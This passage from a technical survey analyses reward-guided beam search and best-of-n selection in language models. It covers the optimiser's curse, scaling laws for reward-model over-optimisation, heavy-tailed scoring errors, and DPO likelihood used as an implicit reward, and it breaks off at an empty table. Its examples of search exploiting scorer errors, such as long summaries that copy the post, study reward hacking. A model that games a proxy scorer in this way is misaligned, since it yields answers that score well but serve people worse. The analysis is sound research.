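The value function in this example is the usual one, the *average* reward over the generator's own continuations. But the goal of the search is to find the best answer it can reach, and a prefix with a low average can still lead to an excellent answer. If each prefix were scored by the reward of its best possible completion, a prefix of 0 would score 1 and a prefix of 1 would score 1/512, and beam search would find a full-reward answer at any width, even 1.

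Pruning to the top b discards useful information in the averages. If we instead pick each digit at random, in proportion to the exact value of the prefix it leads to, the first digit is 0 one time in three, and a run that starts with 0 always ends at a full-reward string. The average reward is therefore above 1/3, and ten tries all miss the full reward less than 2% of the time. Unguided sampling would need about 2,000 tries for each success. The same paper develops a sampler that can also backtrack, to cope with errors in the value model. It notes that on other problems beam search can find higher rewards than sampling does.

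A second example uses a value function that gives extra weight to high rewards, which moves its estimate from the average towards the best case. Beam search still fails unless the beam width is at least exponential or the extra weight is very strong.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes training a preference model to score prefixes by their best completion directly. The training adds a constraint that each prefix should score as high as its best one-token extension:

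V(prefix) = max over next tokens v of V(prefix + v).

Applying this constraint repeatedly carries the score of the best finished answer back to the start. Training alternates between the constraint and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on complete answers. The best-completion score is the right target for finding the highest proxy score, but it is risky when the preference model makes mistakes. In the original tree, C led to the answer with the highest proxy score and the worst true quality. Scoring each partial answer by its best completion would have ranked C first, so the search would have returned that answer even at width 1.

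Learned value models add errors of their own, and a wider beam helps with some of them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which the reward is the share of 1s in a binary string and the value model's scores are correct but one token late, so they never reflect the newest token. In a width-1 search, both possible next digits get the same score, so every choice is a guess. A width-2 search can keep both digits until the next round, when the scores reflect them, and then delete the worse one. It gets every digit right except possibly the last.

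### When likelihood does the pruning

Another version of the search uses the generator's likelihood to decide which prefixes to keep, and uses the preference model only to choose among the finished answers. He, Cheng and colleagues analysed this version in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (September 2026). They assume that the search can sample from the generator but can't read its exact probabilities, so it estimates them from the frequencies of N next tokens sampled at each prefix.

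The search needs more samples when the correct next token is rarer. Let C be one divided by that token's probability, so C = 100 if the generator writes it once in 100 draws. He and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time, for any number of samples per prefix N up to C²/16 and any beam width from 2 to N/2. At C = 100, even 625 samples per prefix may not be enough, although they include the correct token about six times.

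A two-token answer shows where the square comes from. Suppose the correct first token has probability 1/100 and 100,000 wrong tokens share the rest equally. After the correct first token, the probabilities for the second token follow the same pattern. After any wrong first token, there are two equally likely continuations. The correct answer then has probability 1/10,000, and any answer with a wrong first token has probability at most about 1/200,000.

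Now the search draws 400 samples at each prefix. The correct first token appears about 4 times, which gives a fair estimate of 1/100. Nearly 400 wrong tokens appear once each, so the search estimates each one's probability at 1/400, about 250 times too high. After the second token, the correct answer has an estimated probability of about 1/10,000, while each surviving wrong start contributes two answers estimated at about 1/800. At any width from 2 to 200, the wrong answers fill the beam. A width of 1 would usually return the correct answer, because the correct token normally has the highest count at each step.

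The correct answer's estimate shrinks as 1/C², while any token seen at least once gets an estimate of at least 1/N. Raising N can remove the illusion, but N has to grow with the square of C. The formal proof assumes a vocabulary much larger than C⁴, which is over six million tokens at the smallest C it covers, though the example above works with 100,000.

He and colleagues' remedy, *confidence-filtered beam search*, deletes any token whose estimated probability is below a threshold before the usual top-b selection. In theory the threshold sits slightly below the correct token's true probability. For the two-token answer this is 1/200, or 2 appearances in 400 draws, so the filter removes every token drawn only once. For a fixed answer length and error rate, the number of samples needed at each prefix with this filter grows almost linearly with C instead of quadratically. It also grows roughly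 with the square of the answer's length.

The filter requires the probability of the correct token, which is unknown in a real search. The practical version keeps tokens that appear at least 0.3 times as often as the most frequent token at that prefix. It applies the earlier fixed-distance rule to individual tokens, then allots a fixed number of places. In simulations, the filter helped most on the hardest problems, where the generator had a 1% chance of writing the correct answer in one attempt. On easier problems, ordinary beam search caught up when given enough samples.

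The performance of both beam searches also fell less than that of whole-answer methods as answers got longer. If the generator gets each step right 80% of the time, an independent attempt at a 50-step answer succeeds about once in 70,000 tries. A search that can keep a correct prefix only has to get the next step right, and each try at that step has an 80% chance of success.

The guarantee for the filtered search depends on a strong assumption: at every length, the correct prefix must be more likely than every other prefix of that length, by an average of at least κ nats per token, where κ > 0. He and colleagues show that some such condition is necessary, because without one a width-1 search can lose the correct answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

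The assumption also implies that, given a correct prefix, the generator's most likely next token is always the correct one, so greedy decoding with exact probabilities would find the correct answer without a beam. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover prompts on which exact greedy decoding gives a wrong answer, which are the prompts for which people usually turn to search. On some of these prompts, the practical filter would almost always delete the correct token, for example when that token has probability 1% and the most likely one has 50%. The assumption looks even weaker for summaries and chat, since many different answers can be good and likelihood matched people's choices no better than chance in the comparison by Stiennon's team.

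Even when the correct answer survives to the end, the preference model can reject it. He and colleagues' bound on the lost reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, includes the term

2√(C̄ · ε²),

where ε² is the preference model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers and C̄ is one divided by the probability that the generator writes the whole correct answer in a single attempt. At the error level in their simulations, ε² = 0.01, this term reaches 1 when C̄ = 25, so the bound guarantees nothing if a single attempt has a 4% chance of success or less. More samples and wider beams don't reduce it. The term grows with C̄ because a small average error on ordinary answers can hide large errors on rare ones, and the final selection can pick out a rare answer that the preference model scores far too high.

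## Why the top-scoring candidate tends to be overrated

A search for the highest score finds good answers, but it also finds answers that the scorer has overrated, because both kinds score well. To separate the two effects, we write the proxy score of candidate i as

S_i = Q_i + E_i,

where Q_i is its true quality and E_i is the scorer's error. Suppose the scorer is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero for any candidate we pick in advance. We can't pick the winner of a selection in advance. A large positive error helps a candidate win, so winners' errors tend to be positive.

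In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and t the candidate with the highest true quality. Then

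S_w − Q_w ≥ S_w − Q_t ≥ S_t − Q_t.

The left inequality holds because t is at least as good as w, and the right one because w scored at least as high as t. The true qualities alone determine t, so t's error averages zero, and w's error therefore averages at least zero. w's average error is above zero whenever errors can push another candidate's score above t's. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

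If all the candidates are equally good, their scores differ only by error, so the top score is the one with the most positive error. If the errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top score overstates quality by an average of 0.85 for 3 candidates and 1.54 for 10.

The top-scoring candidate is overrated less when candidates share the same errors. Suppose two equally good candidates each score too high or too low by the same amount, with equal chances. If their errors are independent, the winner is overrated 75% of the time. If their errors always match, the winner is overrated half the time and its average error is zero. In beam search, candidates from the same parent share most of their text and probably some of their error. If the scorer overrates the shared text, all of that parent's continuations gain an advantage over candidates from other parents.

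### An overrated winner can still be a good choice

That the winning score overstates quality doesn't imply that more search lowers quality. An example with three candidates of quality −Δ, 0 and Δ shows the difference. The scores again have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these averages, which replace figures that a simulation error had made too low in the original article:

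| Gap Δ | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance that the best candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With Δ = 1, the top-scoring candidate's score is too high by 0.54 on average, but choosing that candidate is still clearly better than picking at random. The best candidate gets the top score 73% of the time, so the chosen candidate's average quality is at least 0.46, compared with 0 for a random pick.

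Enlarging the pool can increase both the overstatement and the quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, gives a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and normal. If both average zero, a candidate with score s has an average quality of

s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)),

where Var is the variance. If quality and error have the same variance, half of any high score is quality and half is error. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, best-of-n gives these averages:

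| Pool size n | Score of the winner | Quality of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The top candidate's score becomes a worse estimate of its quality as the pool grows, but the selected answers keep improving. A noisier scorer slows this improvement but doesn't reverse it.

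Selecting at every step, rather than only among complete answers, further increases both the quality of the chosen answer and the error in its score. In the earlier ten-step example, where the steps' contributions add up, suppose each step's quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best of 16 versions of each step then gives a total score of about 25 points, of which 12.5 are error. Choosing the best of 16 complete answers gives about 7.9 points, again half error.

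Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior expectation of how good the options are. In this example, that means halving every score. The halved scores are correct on average even for the winner, but they rank the candidates in the same order, so the search returns the same answer.

### A limit on the useful pool size

Dalal and colleagues used the optimiser's curse to derive a limit on how wide a beam should be. They considered a single selection from a pool of n candidates, one correct and n − 1 wrong. The correct candidate's quality is higher than that of each wrong one by Δ, and each score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ.

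The correct candidate gets one draw of the error, while the best of the wrong candidates has the highest of n − 1 draws. In a large pool, this raises the best wrong score by roughly

σ√(2 log(n − 1))

above the quality of the wrong candidates. Dalal and colleagues take search to be useful as long as this bonus is smaller than Δ. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

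Since their pool size is the square of the beam width, the corresponding width is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool n̂ | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

A modest improvement in the scorer greatly raises the limit, because Δ/σ is squared inside an exponential. Increasing this ratio from 2 to 3 makes the useful pool almost eleven times as large.

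The approximation for the bonus makes the limit too low at these sizes. With Δ/σ = 2, the exact average of the best wrong score reaches the correct candidate's score when the pool is about 28, compared with 8 under the approximation.

The paper's abstract describes the limit as the beam width beyond which search degrades performance, but a later remark calls it a conservative lower bound, beyond which search may continue to help, for two reasons: a beam keeps k candidates, so it loses the correct one only when at least k wrong ones outscore it, and a real pool often contains several correct candidates.

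The remark fits the assumptions better than the abstract does. With Δ/σ = 2 and a pool of 8, right at the limit, the top candidate is correct 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. With Δ/σ = 1 and a pool of 16, about six times the limit, it is correct 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. At n̂, the correct candidate and its best rival have roughly equal average scores, but the remaining wins are split among many rivals.

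Keeping only one correct candidate in the pool also makes larger pools look worse than they are, because every added candidate is wrong, whereas a real generator would add some correct ones too. If each candidate instead has a 10% chance of being correct, with Δ/σ = 1, the returned answer is correct 10% of the time with one candidate, 34% with 16 and 52% with 100, although n̂ is only 2.6.

Under these assumptions accuracy can't fall, because a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct. With Δ = σ = 1, each additional point multiplies the odds of being correct by e, about 2.72. A larger pool produces a higher top score and therefore a better chance of a correct answer. Beyond n̂, the argument no longer guarantees that search helps, but it doesn't show that search does harm.

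### The same beams with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues tested their account on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions across ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. Three generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered the questions at beam widths from 1 (no selection) to 4, with up to 24 reasoning steps.

One scorer was the generator's own perplexity, which measures how predictable the reasoning so far was, averaged over its tokens. The other was a process reward model called Math-Shepherd. The search ranked candidates by the latest step's score alone. These are the percentages of correct answers:

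| Generator | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

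With perplexity as the scorer, widening the beam from 1 to 4 left Qwen unchanged, while Llama dropped 5.4 points and Mistral 3.9. With the process reward model, all three gained, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. These changes are quite uncertain. If we treat the reported standard errors at the two widths as independent, the two losses are about 1.2 and 1.5 standard errors and the three gains about 2 each. Comparing the same subjects at both widths might be more precise, because some of the reported variation is between subjects.

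The contrast between the scorers supports the general claim that a better scorer makes a wider beam more useful. It doesn't test the formula for n̂, because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ. They inferred the limits, 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model, from the same accuracy figures that the limits are meant to explain. With the process reward model, accuracy didn't peak below width 4 for any of the three generators, so the experiment didn't find a turning point for that scorer. Wider beams needed too much compute, since a single subject and random seed at width 4 took about a week on one A100 processor.

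If the losses with perplexity are real, equal normal noise can't explain them, because selection under such noise would do no worse than a random pick. Wrong steps may often have been more predictable than correct ones, which would make Δ negative on those questions. The errors may also have been larger for some kinds of step than for others, or shared by many candidates. Dalal and colleagues treat the errors as independent because the scorer handles each candidate separately, but a scorer that favours fluent text overrates every fluent wrong step in the pool.

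Mistral's accuracy on high-school biology was 63.0% with a beam width of 1 and 59.7% with a beam width of 4. In one traced search, a wrong path scored −3.0405 and beat the correct path, which scored −3.0496, by 0.009 points. The top two candidates were less than 0.1 points apart in 44.3% of 2,770 selections.

In 25 questions that beam search answered correctly at width 1 but wrongly at width 4, the wrong answer consistently had the higher score. Dalal and colleagues call this *reward inversion*. These cases confirm that the search can overrate wrong answers, but a wider search usually returns a higher score whether its answer is right or wrong. Measuring the harm would also require the questions answered correctly only at width 4.

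### When a very high score becomes a bad sign

A larger pool can be harmful even when the scorer is unbiased, if the scorer's errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Suppose half of a generator's answers are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of 0. Each group's scores are normally distributed with a mean equal to its true quality, and the standard deviation is 1 for good answers and 1.5 for bad ones.

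Among answers scoring above 2, about 63% are good. The share falls to 50% above 3, 26% above 4 and 7% above 5. Bad answers have a lower average score, but their scores spread more widely, so they make up most of the highest-scoring answers. An answer is most likely to be good at a score of 1.8, where the chance is 69%. At any score above 3.5, it is more likely to be bad than good.

Best-of-n then behaves like this:

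| Pool size n | Average score of the winner | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.85 | 65% |
| 16 | 2.73 | 61% |
| 100 | 3.64 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 4.63 | 21% |

As the pool grows, the proxy score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at a small pool size and then falls. By n = 100, the search does worse than returning the generator's first answer. Small pools help because their top-scoring candidates mostly score between 1 and 3, where a higher score is still a fairly good sign of higher quality.

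A learned scorer plausibly makes unequal errors of this kind. A preference model was trained on many ordinary answers and can score them fairly consistently. It was trained on few strange or badly broken answers, so its scores for these may be far too high or far too low. The search discards those with scores that are too low and keeps those with scores that are too high.

Here, unlike in the equal-noise example, Smith and Winkler's remedy would change the ranking. Converting each score into a probability that the answer is good would place an answer that scores 2 above one that scores 5. That conversion requires knowing how the errors differ between the two groups, which can't be determined from the score alone.

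*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a related example in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have normally distributed scoring errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the others have no error. The scorer is unbiased at every level of quality. But as we raise the score threshold for accepting an answer, the average quality of the accepted answers eventually returns to the average of the base distribution. This happens because an extremely high score is more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an excellent answer scored correctly.

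### Errors with heavy tails

Even errors that are independent of quality can remove the benefit of search if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A normal distribution has a light tail.

Whether a high-scoring answer is good depends on how often large scoring errors occur. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, an answer that scores 10 most likely has a quality of 5 and an error of 5, so a search that reaches such scores finds excellent answers. But if the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 answers, while a quality above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. Nearly all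 the answers that score above 10 are then ordinary ones with a large error.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for selection by a score threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of accepted answers can rise at moderate thresholds but returns to the base average as the threshold keeps increasing. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

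Keeping the KL divergence from the base distribution small doesn't by itself prevent heavy-tailed error from inflating the proxy score. With the 1/x³ tail, an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. A generator altered to produce such answers 1% of the time would have an average score about 15 points higher, but the same average quality. Its divergence would be just 0.15 nats. Best-of-n can't favour those answers as strongly at so small a divergence, because it makes any answer at most n times as likely.

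Kwa and colleagues tested whether real preference models have heavy-tailed errors. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open models, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The score distributions looked roughly normal, except for one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also used an optimisation method to search for sequences with extreme scores. A policy that returned the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13 nats.

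These tests suggest that the scores have light tails, but a search through more than 10^2000 possible sequences can easily miss the worst ones. A light-tailed score is also only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the errors are light-tailed, the drops in quality that other researchers have measured must come from a dependence between error and quality, as in the examples with unequal errors.

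### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation before 2022, but human labels were too expensive for them to measure it carefully. Gao's team replaced the human labellers with a second preference model. This *gold scorer*, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used the smaller models to score answers for best-of-n and the gold scorer to measure the quality of the winners.

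As n grew, the average gold score first rose and then fell. The team found that it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL,

where R is the gain in gold score over the base distribution, KL is the best-of-n divergence given earlier, and α and β are constants fitted for each scorer. They chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers. They then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it gave accurate predictions.

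The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to a pool of about n = 148 candidates. The average gain is 1.00 there, 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000, and it would reach zero at roughly n = 24 million. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

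With normal scores, the average top score grows roughly in proportion to d. If the error were normal and independent of quality, the top candidate's average quality would be a fixed fraction of that score, so it would also grow roughly in proportion to d. Gao's team interpret α as the slope that remains after this ordinary loss to noise. The −βd² term still needs explaining, because it bends the curve downwards, which independent normal noise cannot do.

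Over-optimisation may come mostly from answers unlike the scorer's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the scorer may learn to reward length without limit. The search then selects answers that are longer than is useful. The scorer's error varies with the kind of answer, and the search favours the kinds that the scorer overrates most.

As scorers grew larger, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and answers peaked at a higher quality. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that scorers with the same error on held-out comparisons were about equally robust, whether they had reached that error through more parameters or more data.

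Over-optimisation was about the same with a generator of 6 billion parameters as with one of 1.2 billion. The larger generator started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

These smooth curves average over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55).

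The gold scorer rated the pothole above the sponge, though most people would consider the sponge the right answer. The gold scorer is itself a model with errors, so the experiment measures how far one preference model departs from another. It also labelled the training pairs without the disagreement found among people. Gao's team acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

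### What later work adds

Khalaf and colleagues found the same rise and fall with other models. They trained scorers with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger preference model, and reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. Each scorer ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the larger model's score rose and then fell as n increased. In others, the scorer's rankings conflicted with the larger model's from the start, so it was best to return an answer without using the scorer to select it.

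According to one theorem, average quality either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline steadily. The theorem doesn't imply that quality must eventually fall with every imperfect scorer.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative quality measure, but it needs a further condition. Suppose answers have a quality of 1 if they lie between the 40th and 70th percentiles of the proxy ranking or in its top 1%, and 0 otherwise. Average quality is then 0.31 at n = 1, 0.35 at n = 2, 0.12 at n = 10 and 0.63 at n = 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. Average quality does have a single peak if quality rises and then falls along the proxy ranking. Without such a condition, a fall at moderate n doesn't rule out a later recovery.

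The pattern also appears outside search. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate preference model. The measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained generator's answers to those in the dataset. The best-fitting curve was d(α − β log d), the form Gao's team had found for reinforcement learning. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence.

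Best-of-n and reinforcement learning thus need different formulas. In experiments by Gao's team, reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak and to pass it, though the two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score. The team lists beam search among the methods it did not test. A peak measured for best-of-n at, say, 4 nats therefore can't be used to locate the peak for a beam search that selects at every step.

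## Summaries and chat replies: beam width against judged preference

Gao's team measured over-optimisation with best-of-n, which selects only once. Rafailov and colleagues varied the beam width on summaries of Reddit posts and found a similar rise and fall in quality. The summaries improved up to a width of 5, then got worse and much longer. Their search ranked text by its likelihood under a generator already trained on preferences, rather than by a separate preference model, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing what that likelihood measures.

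### Likelihood as a preference score

The generator learned by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without building a preference model first. In theory, DPO looks for the tuned model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model from untuned model),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the untuned model. The link to likelihood takes three steps:

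1. The best tuned model multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward: π_tuned(y|x) = π_untuned(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives β log π_tuned(y|x) = r(x,y) + β log π_untuned(y|x) − β log Z(x).
3. Z(x) drops out of the ranking as before, so the most likely answer is the one with the highest r(x,y) + β log π_untuned(y|x).

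The second term is the penalty. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1.0 and an untuned log-probability of −60, while answer B has 1.5 and −70. With β = 0.1, the totals are −5.0 and −5.5, so a likelihood search ranks A higher despite its lower reward. With β = 0.01 and the same rewards, the totals are 0.4 and 0.8, so it ranks B higher.

For a prefix, the same algebra gives

β log π_tuned(prefix) = V(prefix) + β log π_untuned(prefix) − V(prompt),

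where V is β times the logarithm of the average of e^(r/β) over the untuned model's completions. V lies between the average reward and the best one. If nine completions in ten earn 1 and the tenth earns 5, the average is 1.4, and V is 1.48 at β = 10, 2.85 at β = 1 and 4.77 at β = 0.1. A small β therefore scores a prefix by something close to its best completion.

This partly answers Rashid and colleagues' objection that training on complete answers leaves prefix scores undetermined. In a language model, the probability of a prefix equals the total probability of its completions, so fixing the scores of all complete answers also fixes the prefix scores. Real training data covers only a tiny share of possible answers, so the guarantee applies only to an ideal model.

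Rafailov and colleagues also looked at how a trained model scores individual tokens. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level position" to "management position". The implicit reward, β times the log-ratio of tuned to untuned probability, changed mainly at the two errors. A search using these scores could drop a prefix soon after it stated a wrong figure. However, the evidence is limited to a handful of examples, with no measured error rate.

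Rafailov and colleagues point out that every language model is the exact optimum for some reward. A likelihood search is therefore always a search over some implicit reward, but we can't tell from the derivation whether that reward matches what people want.

### Summaries at widths 1, 5 and 20

Rafailov and colleagues used Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate summaries, then applied DPO with the human comparisons from Stiennon's team, once for each of three values of β. Each tuned model summarised 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one people had preferred in the dataset, showing the two in random order.

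A beam width of 5 raised the win rate by 10–15% over a width of 1. Beyond 5, the win rate fell and average length grew sharply. The fall is more believable because GPT-4, the judge, is known to favour longer text, which should have helped the wide-beam summaries.

I'd put less weight on the size of the gain.

With 256 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 4 points if the two sets of judgements are independent, so a gain of 10 points would be a little over two standard errors. The paper gives a sampling temperature of 1.0, which suggests that the width 1 baseline used random sampling rather than greedy decoding. If so, some of the gain at width 5 may come from avoiding unlikely tokens, which greedy decoding would also do.

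The paper prints summaries of three posts from the model trained with β = 0.1. Their lengths in words are:

| Post | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to draw | 32 | 43 | 51 |
| A syringe at work | 39 | 55 | 200 |
| A man in a wheelchair | 33 | 48 | 48 |

In the wheelchair post, a security guard pushes a stranded man to hospital and reflects that he would have missed the man if he had been wearing headphones. The width-1 summary reversed this and had the guard helping *because* he was wearing headphones. The width-5 summary corrected the mistake, and the width-20 summary was the same text with one extra comma.

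For the syringe post, the summary at width 5 already ended with a sentence copied word for word from the post. At width 20, the search produced a complete summary, then copied out the post from its first sentence until the text broke off. A few summaries that ran on like this could account for much of the growth in average length, but three examples are too few to tell how common they were.

### Why the summaries grew

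Rafailov and colleagues take the growing length as a sign of reward over-optimisation. The rival explanation is that wide likelihood searches degrade text even without preference training, as they do in translation. Rafailov and colleagues do not report whether the search ranked candidates by total log-probability or by the average per token, and this determines which explanation the length supports.

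Suppose a 40-token summary has a log-probability of −40, and the search could extend it with 160 copied tokens at −0.05 each, for a total of −48. If the search ranks by total log-probability, the longer version ranks higher only when the model gives stopping after the 40th token a probability below about 1 in 3,000. If it ranks by average log-probability per token, the longer version ranks much higher, at −0.24 against about −1.

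If beams were ranked by total log-probability, the growth in length would mean that the tuned models had made stopping very improbable, as a learned reward for length would do. If they were ranked by average log-probability per token, any model that copies fluently could produce the same growth, even one not trained on human preferences. The obvious control is to run the same beam searches on the untuned model, but the published comparison covers only tuned models.

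DPO itself can also cause high-likelihood text to be bad. Averaged over the untuned model's own answers, the implicit reward equals −β × KL(untuned model from tuned model), which can't be positive. This average starts at zero and falls as training moves the model away from the untuned one. Developers commonly train the untuned model to imitate the answers people chose before they apply DPO, so DPO tends to make even those chosen answers less likely.

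The lost probability moves to other answers. Suppose the untuned model gives 30% to a chosen answer, 30% to a rejected one and 40% to a third answer that nobody compared. After DPO with β = 1, the figures might be 20%, 2% and 78%. The tuned model then predicts a 91% preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, which may be exactly right. But its most likely answer is the third one, which is the kind of answer a wide likelihood search is designed to find. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this shift towards answers outside the data could cause overfitting.

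They repeated the search with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the research group CarperAI had tuned on the same summarisation data using *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Widths of 1, 2, 5 and 7 fitted in memory. At width 2 the win rate rose and the summaries got shorter, so GPT-4's bias towards longer summaries can't explain that gain. Beyond 2, the win rate fell and length jumped. So the pattern isn't unique to DPO, but this test has no untuned control either. The models also differ in size as well as training, so the test can't show that PPO made the win rate peak at a smaller width than it did with the DPO model.

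Zhou and colleagues ran beam search on likelihood alone with four Llama chat models, using a width of 16 for the two smaller models and 4 for the two with 70 billion parameters. They tested the replies on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each reply with one of its own. The *length-controlled win rate*, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer replies, rose for two models and fell for two. Each change was less than a point, which is within sampling error. Two separate reward models, UltraRM-13B and Starling-RM-34B, gave the beam-search replies lower average scores in all eight comparisons.

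Zhou and colleagues suggest that the implicit rewards of these chat models don't match GPT-4 Turbo's preferences very well. Their result shows that preference-trained likelihood is an unreliable guide for general chat. Since each model had only one beam setting, we can't tell from this result whether judged preference declines as the beam widens.

### Steering a large generator with a small pair

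In the main method of Zhou and colleagues, a large model writes the candidates, and a small tuned model and its untuned version score them by the log-ratio of their probabilities. Subtracting the untuned log-probability removes the penalty term from the likelihood score and leaves only the reward. In place of the penalty, sampling limits the search, which can choose only among the few continuations that the large model produces. Rafailov and colleagues had guessed that drawing candidates from a separate model might help prevent reward hacking.

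Zhou and colleagues first tested this on summaries. They trained a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer on human comparisons, which matched held-out human choices 73.6% of the time. They then used its labels to train a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which steered generators of up to 8 billion parameters. With b = 4, m = 4 and chunks of 5 tokens, the search got higher gold scores than best-of-16 with every generator and nearly matched direct tuning of the large models.

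Zhou and colleagues also varied b and m while holding the pool at 16. The best setting for summaries was b = 8 and m = 2. For a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, it was b = 1 and m = 16. They think the wider beam helps summaries escape local optima, where the search keeps a candidate that scores well early and drops others that would have turned out better.

Weaker selection could also explain it. With b = 8 and m = 2, the search keeps half its candidates each round, while with b = 1 and m = 16 it keeps one in sixteen. For a 50-token summary, the earlier limit on divergence is 9.0 nats in the wide setting and 27.7 in the narrow one. Medium-length chunks also worked best for summaries, although shorter chunks allow more selection. Both results would make sense if GPT-2's scores were too unreliable on summaries for the strongest selection to work well. Plotting the proxy and gold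 scores together at each setting would help distinguish the two explanations.

For chat, Zhou and colleagues used two existing 7-billion-parameter pairs, Zephyr and Tulu, each a tuned model with its untuned version. The chunks were 30 tokens long, or 100 for GPT-3.5, which they could reach only through an interface that made frequent scoring expensive. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter generators had b = m = 4, and the others b = m = 2. Best-of-n used the same pool size and the same scorer. These are the length-controlled win rates, in per cent:

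| Generator | Unsteered | Best-of-n, Zephyr | Beam, Zephyr | Best-of-n, Tulu | Beam, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
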